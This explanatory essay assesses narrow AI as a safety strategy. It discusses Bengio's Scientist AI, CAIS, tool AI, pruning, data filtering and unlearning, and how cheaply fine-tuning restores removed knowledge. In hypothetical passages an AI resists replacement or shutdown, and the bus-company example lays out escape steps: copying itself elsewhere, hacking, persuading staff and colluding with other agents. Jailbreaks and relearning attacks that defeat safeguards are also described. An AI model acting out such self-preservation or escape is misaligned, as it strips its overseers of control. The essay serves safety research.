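Many local systems would probably run on a model that somebody else had trained. In the design that Leibo and colleagues describe, the provider of the shared model keeps control of the basic safety limits, and so holds a veto that no community can override. If the provider changes the model, the Catholic hospice's assistant may start to discuss assisted dying differently, and the hospice's contract with its patients would not bind the provider.

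Tang and Green prefer models that communities can download and run on their own hardware. The provider then can't alter or withdraw a copy already in use. Te Hiku gets a similar advantage from its free software, although it still needed Nvidia's chips. But a downloaded model keeps the values and weaknesses it acquired in training, and few communities could afford to train a replacement.

Civic AI claims that thousands of separate kami would have no common point of failure, which would be true if they had different origins. But if 9,000 out of 10,000 came from the same three models, a flaw in one of those models could affect thousands of communities at once, however carefully each had written its contract.

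## Why narrowness is expected to reduce the risk of losing control

A community's rules for its AI system, however careful, will do little good if the system can get around them. Advocates of narrow systems think a system with few abilities is much less likely to do so. This control claim leads to the practical rule that developers should withhold every skill and permission the job doesn't require.

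This argument does not assume that an AI would be malicious. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that some aims are useful for almost any goal. An agent told to win as many customers as possible will win fewer if somebody switches it off, so staying on helps it reach its goal even though nobody asked for that. Training can also produce the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

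Researchers don't yet know how to prevent such failures reliably. Limiting a system's abilities is attractive because it doesn't depend on getting the goals right. An agent with a bad goal is less dangerous if it has little ability to pursue it.

### What a plan against human control would require

Suppose a bus company intends to replace its AI system next month, and the system has acquired the goal of staying in use. It could try to run a copy of itself on computers that the company doesn't control. The table compares what two systems could do to carry out this plan. One is a capable general agent that runs the company's office and has email, a payment card and permission to run programs. The other is a route planner that receives addresses and traffic data and returns the quickest order of stops.

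| What the plan requires | General agent | Route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the replacement | Can read the managers' email | Sees only addresses and traffic |
| Planning over several weeks | Can divide a long task into steps and keep notes | Plans journeys and starts afresh with each request |
| Hiding the plan | Can write a misleading report | Can only return a route |
| Getting into other computers | Can look for security flaws or open an account | Has no means of doing so |
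| Paying for them | Has a payment card | Has no money |
| Getting people to help | Can persuade an employee or hire a contractor | Can send a driver down the wrong road |
| Recovering from a setback | Can try a different approach | Can recalculate the route |

The route planner may still be much better than the agent at planning routes. Bengio and colleagues mention systems for chess, protein structures and cancer detection that outperform people in their own fields, and sometimes outperform powerful general systems too. They think such systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control.

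If a plan needs every one of its steps to work, its chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

where each p is the chance of completing a step once the earlier ones have worked. An agent with a 90% chance at each of six steps succeeds 53% of the time. If its chance of getting into other computers falls to 1%, it succeeds only 0.6% of the time.

These invented numbers make the argument look stronger than it is, because an agent may have several ways to complete a step. An agent that can't break into a computer might persuade an employee to reveal the password. If persuasion works half the time, the chance of getting access rises from 1% to about 50%, and the chance that the whole plan succeeds rises to about 30%. Bengio and colleagues similarly point out that an AI on an isolated computer can still affect the world through the people who operate it.

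Developers therefore gain little by removing hacking skills from a system that can still persuade people well. A route planner is safer because it lacks nearly all the skills it would need to escape human control. A tenancy adviser built on a general-purpose model may have all of these skills, with only filters blocking their use, so the argument applies to it only as long as the filters work.

### Tools that only advise

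Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early proposal of this kind in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. In the passage that *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, he argues that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which is far better than he is at planning routes but does not pursue a goal. It compares the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent could do the same calculation and then drive the car.

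Karnofsky's proposal takes away a system's power to carry out its plans, but it doesn't require the system to be narrow. In principle, a tool AI could advise on every subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, answered him in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he classified such a tool as a kind of "planning Oracle".

One difficulty is that people can't always check a tool's advice. A driver can see whether a route goes roughly the right way, but a finance minister who asks for a ten-year economic plan may receive thousands of connected steps that nobody fully understands. If she follows the plan anyway, the tool will have nearly as much influence as an agent. Narrowness would help here, because people who use a tool for one job can learn to recognize its mistakes. The other difficulty is that companies have a reason to turn tools into agents, because many people would rather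 have a task done for them than be told how to do it.

### General services without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) questioned whether advanced AI has to be an agent and criticised the habit of treating it as a single mind that pursues goals. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), starts from the way people already produce AI, through research and development made up of many separate tasks. As AI takes over more of these tasks, it becomes able to develop new AI services.

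Suppose a ferry company wants software that predicts engine faults. One service turns the request into a specification, another gathers engine records, a third trains several models, and a fourth tests them on past breakdowns. The company's engineers approve the result. None of these services needs to understand the whole business or keep working after its part is done, and the same services could next build a program that grades wool. Together they can supply almost any service, so the generality belongs to the development process. Drexler wrote in his 2019 workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, that the C in CAIS "does the work" of the G in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

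CAIS would allow agents, which Karnofsky's proposal would avoid. The EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes Drexler's description of agents as "a class of service-providing products". A self-steering ferry would be one such product. Drexler also thought the services could improve the methods for making services, so AI could advance quickly without any one system rewriting itself.

The plan depends on people keeping the services separate. The ferry company has no obvious need for a single agent that can do everything, but an investor who wants software to make money by any means, with hardly any supervision, has a reason to build one. Joining narrow systems could also combine abilities that their designers had kept apart.

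Large language models have complicated Drexler's account. His report came out a month before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Four years later, in a post also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler wrote that his model of AI development fitted reality "quite well", although the technology had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated. The difference matters for the control claim because one language model can now help write the specification, clean the records, program the software and test it. If all four services at the ferry company use the same general-purpose model, each has broad abilities even though its task is narrow.

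### Three properties in one system

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, argued in 2025 that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence. People are so effective because they have all three. An AI that matched the most capable people in all three could replace humans entirely, whereas other AI would only help them.

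On this view, developers can avoid the worst danger by building systems that lack autonomy, generality or intelligence. A self-driving car can be autonomous and highly skilled if it can only drive. A system that answers difficult questions on every subject can be general and intelligent if it never acts by itself. A clumsy office agent might be general and autonomous but not intelligent enough to resist its owners.

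These combinations don't offer equal protection, because some missing properties are easy to add. Anyone with access to the question-answering system could turn it into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step, carries out that step and reports the result. Adding knowledge of law, finance and human psychology to driving software would be much harder. Narrowness is therefore probably a more durable limit than a lack of autonomy, although narrow driving software can still cause accidents that injure or kill people.

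All three properties come in degrees, which makes Aguirre's idea hard to turn into a rule. A ban on systems that combine them would have to specify how much of each is too much.

### Narrow agents and the Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues divide the danger somewhat differently, into three "pillars of agency": intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence includes knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but unable to move, has none. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another.

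By this definition, even a simple prediction program can be slightly goal-directed. A program trained only to estimate probabilities has no preference, but it acquires one if its developers give twice as much weight to one kind of answer. School software trained to treat a missed dropout as nine times as bad as a false alarm would therefore count as slightly goal-directed, though it could act on its preference only by changing a pupil's score. Bengio and colleagues think that an AI needs all three pillars to cause the disasters they fear, and that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

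They propose two designs that remove different pillars. A narrow agent keeps its goal but has limited knowledge and can take few actions. Developers might train it on data about a single task or on examples produced by a general model. They would then allow it only the actions the task requires, so a driving agent could steer and brake but not send messages. If the developers also kept it from becoming expert in areas like persuasion and hacking, they could be confident that it would not escape "by itself", even if it were far better than people at its job.

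A narrow agent that could not escape control by itself might still do so by colluding with agents that have complementary skills, or by finding a way to make a more capable version of itself. The choice of domain also matters, because a system that only finds security flaws is narrow but has one of the skills most useful for escaping.

The other design, Scientist AI, may have knowledge of every subject, but it has no goals and can take hardly any actions. Its world model generates possible explanations of the evidence, and its inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system retains nothing from one question to the next. In theory, each question has only one correct probability given the world model, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effect on the world.

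But even a correct forecast can affect the world. If the system predicts that a candidate will win an election, some of her supporters may stay at home. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system make its forecast for an imaginary world in which it does not exist or has no influence.

The Scientist AI could also check the actions of other systems, including narrow agents. For a proposed action a, it would average the chance of harm over all the explanations T that might be true:

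$$P(\text{harm} \mid a) = \sum_T P(T \mid \text{data}) \, P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)$$

Suppose an agent at a waterworks wants to close a valve because the pressure has dropped. The Scientist AI finds three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | 70% | 0.1% |
| Small leak | 20% | 1% |
| Blocked main pipe | 10% | 40% |

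The overall chance of harm is about 4.3%. If the waterworks accepts no more than 1%, the Scientist AI blocks the action. A system that considered only the most likely explanation would estimate the risk at 0.1% and let the agent close the valve.

Bengio and colleagues regard a strictly non-agentic AI as the safest kind. It need not be narrow, so if their plan works, people could have broad knowledge without the dangers of a general agent. But their paper sets out a research plan, and the methods behind it had so far worked on short theories in particular fields. Nobody had shown that they would work at the scale of leading general models, whereas narrow agents such as self-driving cars already exist.

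A Scientist AI would also be easier to misuse than a driving agent, because it might help design a weapon as readily as a medicine. A user could even turn it into an agent with the same sort of repeating program that would turn Karnofsky's tool into one. Bengio and colleagues want guardrails, security measures and laws to prevent this. A driving agent needs fewer such precautions, since it can't give a user information about weapons.

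### Complexity as a source of accidents

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) gives a reason, unrelated to an AI's goals, to prefer simpler AI. He draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with software hazards for decades. Its central idea is that safety is a property of the whole system, including the staff and their procedures, so examining one component is not enough to establish it.

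A system's safety depends on more than the reliability of its components. Accurate facial recognition, for example, could help a government persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but air travel can still be safe because airlines can update the forecasts with new measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

Dobbe thinks general-purpose AI suffers from the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge engineer can build. Software has no such physical limit, so programmers can keep adding functions, and patches for the problems those functions cause, until nobody understands the whole system. Nancy Leveson, the engineer whose work Dobbe relies on, considers software most dangerous when nobody understands what it should do, or even what it should not do.

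Safety limits are easier to specify for a narrow system. The designers of a pump that delivers painkillers can set a maximum dose and build that limit into the machine. The developers of a general assistant couldn't write a similar limit for every piece of advice it might give a nurse, and they know less about the ward than the people who work there. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that simpler models will often be the better choice where mistakes can be fatal.

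Dobbe's reasoning supports narrow systems only if the larger system they belong to stays simple too. A hospital that replaced one general assistant with 40 narrow tools would have 780 possible pairs. Most pairs would never affect each other, but someone would have to find out which did. By his principle, showing that each tool is safe when used alone would not be enough.

### Restrained goals

Another group of writers on AI risk would limit the goals of a powerful AI. They call a goal "scope-sensitive" if more power or resources would always allow an agent to achieve more of it. "Prevent as much disease as possible" is scope-sensitive, but "Vaccinate the 10,000 children in this district" is not, because an agent that has vaccinated them all has little use for more power or resources. A restrained AI would pursue only goals that are not scope-sensitive.

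The argument connects the claim about control to value pluralism. If alignment research succeeds and the operators of an extremely powerful AI tell it to remake the world according to their values, everybody with different values may lose as much as if the AI had escaped human control. Whether the operators were a few engineers, a dictator or the winners of a global vote, one set of values would dominate, and people would lose the chance to change their minds later.

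If no powerful AI had unlimited goals, none would have much to gain by taking over. Many groups could keep some power, and their moral views could continue to develop. Limiting AIs' goals would therefore reduce both the risk of losing control and the risk of value imposition.

It is difficult to say which goals are limited, though. One AI might be asked to write a plan for the largest possible profit, and another to carry out whatever the plan contains. Each task is limited, but together the two AIs pursue an unlimited goal. Even the vaccination agent might keep acquiring resources to become more and more certain that it had missed no child. Researchers have studied agents that stop when a result is good enough, which might help.

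A careless developer could also build an unrestrained AI even if all other AIs were restrained. Supporters of restraint hope that enough restrained systems, acting together, could stop it from taking over. Those systems would have to care about preventing this and be powerful enough to do it.

Narrow competence offers some protection if developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended. A route planner that somehow acquired an unlimited goal of making journeys efficient would still only produce routes. A general system could also be restrained by having limited goals, but Bengio and colleagues stress that developers can't yet be sure which goals they have given an AI.

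### Danger within a narrow domain

Narrow systems can be extremely dangerous without escaping anyone's control. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported an experiment with software that proposes molecules for new medicines. The software normally avoided molecules it predicted to be toxic. To study how people might misuse it, the researchers made it look for toxic ones instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the software predicted would be even more poisonous. The researchers did not make any of them, so nobody knows how many would have been as toxic as predicted.

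This software couldn't make long-term plans, deceive its owners or copy itself. It would have passed every test in the bus company example. In a talk on why experts disagree about superintelligent AI, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is that such technology confers power and makes dangerous things easier to make. He thinks people who find a rogue AI implausible are wrong to dismiss the other ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

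Defenders of narrow systems can reply that the researchers controlled their software throughout, and that the danger came from what someone else might ask it to do. The experiment therefore does not refute the claim that narrowness reduces loss of control, but it shows that a narrow system is not necessarily safe. Narrowness may still make misuse easier to manage, because a government can identify the few kinds of software that need special protection, whereas a general-purpose model with the same chemical skill might reach millions of people who wanted it for something else.

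This reply is weaker if the narrow software is easy to copy. Pluralists find narrow systems attractive because a community can own and run a small model without permission from a distant company. But a criminal could run the same model without supervision, which would make the danger harder to contain.

Governments mostly control the later stages of making a chemical weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans developing and producing these weapons by any method, and governments restrict the sale of many of the necessary ingredients. Anyone who wants to use a design still needs the materials and the skill to make the weapon.

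The design software faces fewer rules. The European Union's AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report very large models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The company's researchers recommended that developers restrict access, for example by letting outsiders use a model only through a service its owner can monitor, but that choice is largely left to the owner.

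### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect AI's effects on society to spread over decades, as electricity's did, and supervising AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. If they are right, there is less reason to keep AI narrow.

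AI Snake Oil's essay *AGI is not a milestone* explains its disagreement with common accounts of AI risk by distinguishing capability from power. Capability is a system's capacity to perform specified tasks correctly, while power is its ability to change its environment. The essay criticises a definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for mixing the two. His definition includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, and ordering materials or directing experiments, which people would have to allow. People can therefore let capability grow and still decide how much power to give an AI.

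By this reasoning, a general model that only answers a lawyer's questions is less worrying than a narrow program that controls the gates of a dam. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to have strong business reasons to keep AI under supervision, as they have had with self-driving cars and AI assistants. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to strengthen those reasons where they are too weak.

The main dispute is whether a very capable AI could obtain power that nobody meant to give it. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* treats this as the central disagreement and explains that people who fear superintelligence think greater capability will lead to greater power, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume it will. Bengio and colleagues describe several ways this could happen, including persuasion, bribery and breaking into computers. *AI is not normal technology* rejects the idea that people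 can control advanced AI without technical breakthroughs.

An AI may also gain power because people trust it. According to *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, Narayanan has described a future in which company heads could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. This would be a passive loss of control, because even a system with no permission to spend money or sign a contract would in effect decide what the company does. A narrow system that only forecast sales would leave the other decisions to the people in charge.

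Narayanan and Kapoor are right that we can't judge how much harm a system can do from its narrowness alone. The dam program needs strict limits on its actions even if it can do nothing but run the dam. But permissions work only if people set them correctly every time, and a capable agent may be able to exploit a single mistake. If the bus company accidentally gives its payment card to the office agent, the agent may find a use for it, while the route planner would be unable to use it at all.

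## How to build a model that is strong in one domain only

The route planner has no use for a payment card because it learned about routes and nothing else. Companies might like the same protection in harder jobs, such as advising tenants or writing software, but the best models for these jobs are usually general ones. Anyone who wants a narrow model has to train a new one or take skills away from a general one. Developers have six main ways of trying:

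| Route | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Data about one task | A new model that has seen nothing else |
| Distillation | A large model and examples of one task | A small new model that imitates the large one on that task |
| Pruning | A general model and examples of one task | The same model with many of its parts missing |
| Filtering | The usual mass of training data, minus one subject | A new general model that is ignorant of that subject |
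| Unlearning | A finished general model and texts on an unwanted subject | The same model, adjusted to do badly on that subject |
| Restriction | A finished general model | The same model behind instructions and filters |

Training from scratch, distillation and pruning are meant to produce a model with one skill. Filtering and unlearning usually remove one subject and leave everything else, so a model that has lost virology may still be able to write programs and persuade people. Restriction changes only which of the model's abilities users can reach.

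### Training on one task alone

The simplest method is to train a new model on data about one task. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, point out that this is possible in many fields. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to be trained on a huge collection of text. But the best models for mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. To test whether such breadth can help a model learn a narrow skill, the researchers designed a task simple enough to study closely.

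The task uses parity, which is 1 if a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 if the number is even. In a small version, each input has two control bits followed by four task bits. The control bits determine which task bits count:

| Control bits | Task bits | Positions that count | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 1 0 1 1 | First two | 1 (they contain one 1) |
| 0 1 | 1 0 1 1 | Last two | 0 (they contain two 1s) |
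| 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 | All four | 1 (they contain three 1s) |

The network trains on inputs and correct answers, but it has to learn which positions count. The combined task, in the bottom row, depends on all four. A network that has already learned both simple tasks can solve it by taking the parity of their answers, which here are 1 and 0.

The real experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits. Each of the four simple tasks depended on its own four task bits, so the combined task depended on 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the simple tasks and the combined one, and 27 of them learned the combined task, typically within 200 million examples. They trained another 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples.

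Parity is hard to learn directly because a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still gets only half its answers right, which is no better than guessing. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The simple tasks let a network find the positions four at a time and then combine the results. This probably happens in successive layers, because networks with two hidden layers learned the combined task much faster than networks with one.

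Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived", and it supports only a limited conclusion about large models. Most real skills are useful even when partly learned. For example, someone who has learned loops but not classes can write useful Python programs. The "broad" training data also contained only parts of the combined task. By analogy, a model might have to learn plain English and arithmetic before contract law, but the experiment gives no reason to think it would need virology.

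In at least one field, training on a broader range of data hardly improved a model's performance in the narrower domain. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, including viral proteins in the training data for some models but not others. Leaving them out made almost no difference to how well the models predicted other proteins.

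### Copying one skill from a larger model

Distillation transfers a skill from a large model, the teacher, to a smaller one, the student. Developers run both on examples of the chosen task and adjust the student until its probabilities are close to the teacher's, usually by reducing the KL divergence between them. This can give the student more information than the examples alone. For example, where a programmer wrote "for", the program's text shows only that choice, but a teacher that gives "for" a 70% probability and "while" 25% also shows that "while" would have been reasonable.

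A student that starts with random settings and is trained only on Python has little opportunity to learn what its teacher knows about medicine, but it can pick up traits that nobody notices in the data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment in which training GPT-4.1 on insecure code made it behave badly on other subjects too. The model then wrote sequences of numbers, and all sequences containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, were discarded. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a student misaligned, even though a developer who read them would have found only harmless numbers.

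### Cutting parts out of a general model

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Pruning is an attempt to make a model narrow by deleting the neurons that serve other domains. If some neurons handled only Python and others only cookery, for example, a developer could delete the cookery neurons and have a programming model.

Michaud and colleagues decided what to delete by measuring how much each part mattered to the wanted task. Their score for a part g, such as one neuron with its weights, is

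$$s_g = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_N}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y) - L(f(x;\theta_g^*),y)\big]\Big|$$

D_N is the narrow data, L is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts), θ is the model's weights, and θ*_g is the same weights with part g switched off. The score is the change in average loss when part g is switched off. If a model's loss on Python is 1.30, and it rises to 1.31 without one neuron and to 1.90 without another, the scores are 0.01 and 0.60. The developer deletes neurons in order, starting with the lowest score, until the model is small enough. Switching off every part of a large model in turn takes too long, so for language models the team estimated the scores from the slope of the loss.

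They also tried retraining the network before pruning, with an added penalty called group lasso:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_N}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y)\big] + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

The second term adds up the lengths of the parts' weight vectors. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds 5 to the sum, and one with weights 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.5. The number λ determines how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy. Because the penalty applies to each neuron as a whole, it pushes all the weights of a neuron that the task hardly needs towards zero, and the developer can then delete that neuron.

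In parity networks, pruning alone often failed to separate skills. The team trained networks on two unrelated families of tasks, then pruned them to keep only one family. Even when they pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted tasks, a little retraining often restored some ability on the unwanted ones. The result varied with the network's random initialization. When the team applied the group-lasso penalty before pruning, they could delete more neurons, and retraining did not restore the unwanted tasks at any level of pruning they tried.

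They next tried a more natural task, recognising handwritten even digits, starting from a network that could read all ten digits. They compared how many neurons and training examples pruning, distillation and training from scratch each needed to reach 97% accuracy. Pruning did best, and it was the only method that could consistently reach that accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

In their test closest to commercial AI, Michaud and colleagues narrowed Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to predicting Python code. They deleted between 50% and 95% of its neurons and much of the channel that carries information between layers, then retrained it on Python. For comparison, they trained new models of several sizes from scratch and distilled others from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The pruned models predicted Python code better than either alternative of the same size trained on the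 same amount of Python data.

The comparison favored the pruned models, which started with everything that Meta's much longer training had taught them. The result is useful to a developer who already has a general model, but it doesn't show that a narrow model trained from scratch would still do worse with enough data. Michaud and colleagues call the finding tentative and think better settings would probably have improved all the models.

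Random deletion worked about as well as targeted deletion. In one comparison, Michaud and colleagues removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channel between layers. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the model pruned by score was back to the original loss of about 1.3, while the model pruned at random had a loss of 1.301. They take this as evidence that knowledge of Python is spread through the network. Part of the explanation may be that the scores were poor, quick estimates of the effects of deletion. Their correlation with the true effects was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for the channel between layers, so targeted deletion there was close to random.

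The experiments did not test the digit and Python models on anything else. The pruned Llama is smaller and good at Python, but nobody knows whether it lost its knowledge of medicine or its ability to persuade. If random deletion works equally well, there is little reason to assume that the deleted parts held knowledge of other subjects. Retraining on Python may have damaged other skills, but somebody would have to test this.

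*Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025) did measure both general and specialized skills after pruning. The best method reduced Llama3-8B's average score on general tests of science, mathematics and other school subjects from 64.1 to 47.5, and its average on specialized skills from 38.4 to 29.8. The model kept about three quarters of both, while three rival methods kept only about a third or less of either. None of the four methods produced a strong specialist that had lost its other skills.

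Michaud and colleagues connect the problem to the debate over whether intelligence is one capacity or many. If a general model is a collection of separate skills, copying out one of them should be easier. The Python result doesn't settle the debate, because many separate skills could each be spread over the same neurons.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

A developer can remove documents on a dangerous subject before training a general model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could be relevant to bioweapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text, each roughly three quarters of an English word on average). Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a second program to recheck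 some of those documents and restore harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The team then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on the missing subject. A model could score 46% on the standard set by always choosing the longest answer, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the harder format, where a model has to judge each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

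Removing whole documents also removes useful text, because a news report about a war may contain only one paragraph on disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the loss of medical knowledge by how much less training an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, it would need about 30 times less training than the document-filtered model and more than 7,000 times less than the token-filtered model. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine.

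Filtering depends on labels, and good labels are expensive. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier used by O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of the hazardous documents, more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Shilov and colleagues instead keep the dangerous documents in the training data but store what the model learns from them in a small group of weights. Training on a document labelled "biology" changes only those weights, which the developer sets to zero when training ends. In a smaller test, where the aim was to remove Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the weights set aside for Spanish, so labelling errors did less damage than they did with filtering.

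*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses a similar method, with a separate module for each sensitive subject, including virology and cybersecurity. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. In models with up to 5 billion weights, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. One general model could then serve as several models with different gaps in their knowledge, though each would still be broad.

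Even a well-filtered model can use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. A filtered model with a web search tool might therefore do much of what its developers meant to prevent, although O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same tool could find the information without the model.

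Filtering also works better for some skills than others. Virology is easier to filter out because it has its own journals and vocabulary, but a model can learn persuasion from novels, sales letters and court transcripts, and planning from almost any account of people getting things done. A developer who removed all of this would have little text left. The experiments removed knowledge of biology or medicine, but the control claim depends at least as much on systems being unable to plan, deceive or persuade.

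### Making a finished model forget

Unlearning changes an existing model, which avoids the cost of training a new one. One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces internal numbers close to a random pattern, while other text produces much the same numbers as before. Another, circuit breaking, also disrupts how the model processes text on that subject. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking suppressed knowledge of dangerous biology about as well as filtering did. It also stopped models from using the paper summaries, which filtering could not do.

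Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller set of examples, can undo unlearning. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, the effect of circuit breaking soon disappeared, while the filtered models still lacked knowledge of those threats. A community that downloaded a circuit-broken model and adapted it to local needs could therefore restore a dangerous skill without meaning to. O'Brien and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has.

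### How easily the knowledge returns

Anyone who downloads a model can also try to restore what its developers removed. Researchers imitate this attack by fine-tuning the model on the missing subject until it predicts that subject as well as an ordinary model does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used this test on a new method that combines filtering with active suppression. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table compares their largest model with the one that Shilov and colleagues trained on Wikipedia.

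| Experiment | Method | Tokens needed to relearn the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million weights | Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million |
| | Filtering | 85 to 92 million |
| | Removable weights | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, about 1 billion weights | Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| | Document filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.15 million |
| | Token filtering | 0.23 million |
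| | Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Relearning took about 20 times as much text after suppression as after filtering alone, and this ratio grew with model size, from about three at 113 million weights. The barrier is still low. The suppressed model needed two million tokens of medical text, which is about 15 books, or 0.01% of the text it had originally learned from, while a single book's worth was enough after filtering alone. However, matching an ordinary model's predictions on medical papers does not mean matching its medical ability, and the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one after a longer attack.

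Figures for filtering vary widely, from 0.1 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment to as much as 305 million in the one by O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The experiments used different models, subjects and tests, and Glarou and Jaggi let their attacker use whichever training settings worked fastest. Developers can use the figures to rank methods within one experiment, but not to predict how long a safeguard would last.

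The price of an attack may be a better guide. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long attacks on O'Brien and colleagues' models would cost about $50 in computing time for an attacker who already had suitable text and knew how to use it. They found a similar cost in their own experiments with protein models, which are already much narrower than chatbots. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights and left out viral proteins, since a model trained on them might help someone design a dangerous virus. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences cost $47 to $79 in computing time.

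The protection was also uneven. The largest model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but hardly worse at predicting them in the family that includes influenza. A developer who looked only at the average might have believed that the filter covered both.

Relearning takes little training partly because a general model without medicine still knows English, chemistry and how to interpret a scientific paper, so it can learn medicine much faster than a new model could. The bus company's route planner would learn nothing from the same 15 books, because it can't process text. A general model's ignorance of a subject is therefore a weaker protection than narrowness, even if both models fail the same medical exam today.

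### Putting a narrow interface on a general model

Most companies that sell a specialised assistant probably put instructions and filters around a general model, as with the tenancy adviser, rather than use any of these methods. Instructions and filters cost little and are easy to reverse. Whether a company could afford anything else depends partly on how much a narrow model costs compared with access to a general one.

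A general model with a narrow interface keeps its other abilities when the interface is removed. The tenancy adviser, for example, can write malware or plan a holiday once its filters are gone. Te Hiku's speech recogniser is a narrow model, so it can only turn speech into text, whatever anyone does to its website.

Developers can make the interface stronger by training the model to refuse certain requests. But users have repeatedly found wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get around refusals. Rathi and Radford note that jailbreaks that take little effort have also defeated the filters of companies that don't let people download their models. Those companies can at least update a filter after an attack. If people can download the model, they can run it without the filters and train it to stop refusing.

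The methods also work well together. Rathi and Radford found that a model trained on data with medical tokens removed learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as an ordinary model, with no notable rise in refusals of other requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep a filtered model on its own computers and give trusted users a database with the missing knowledge. A hospital could then get useful answers, while a stranger who got past the safeguards would get little information on the subject from the model.

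### When narrow training has broad effects

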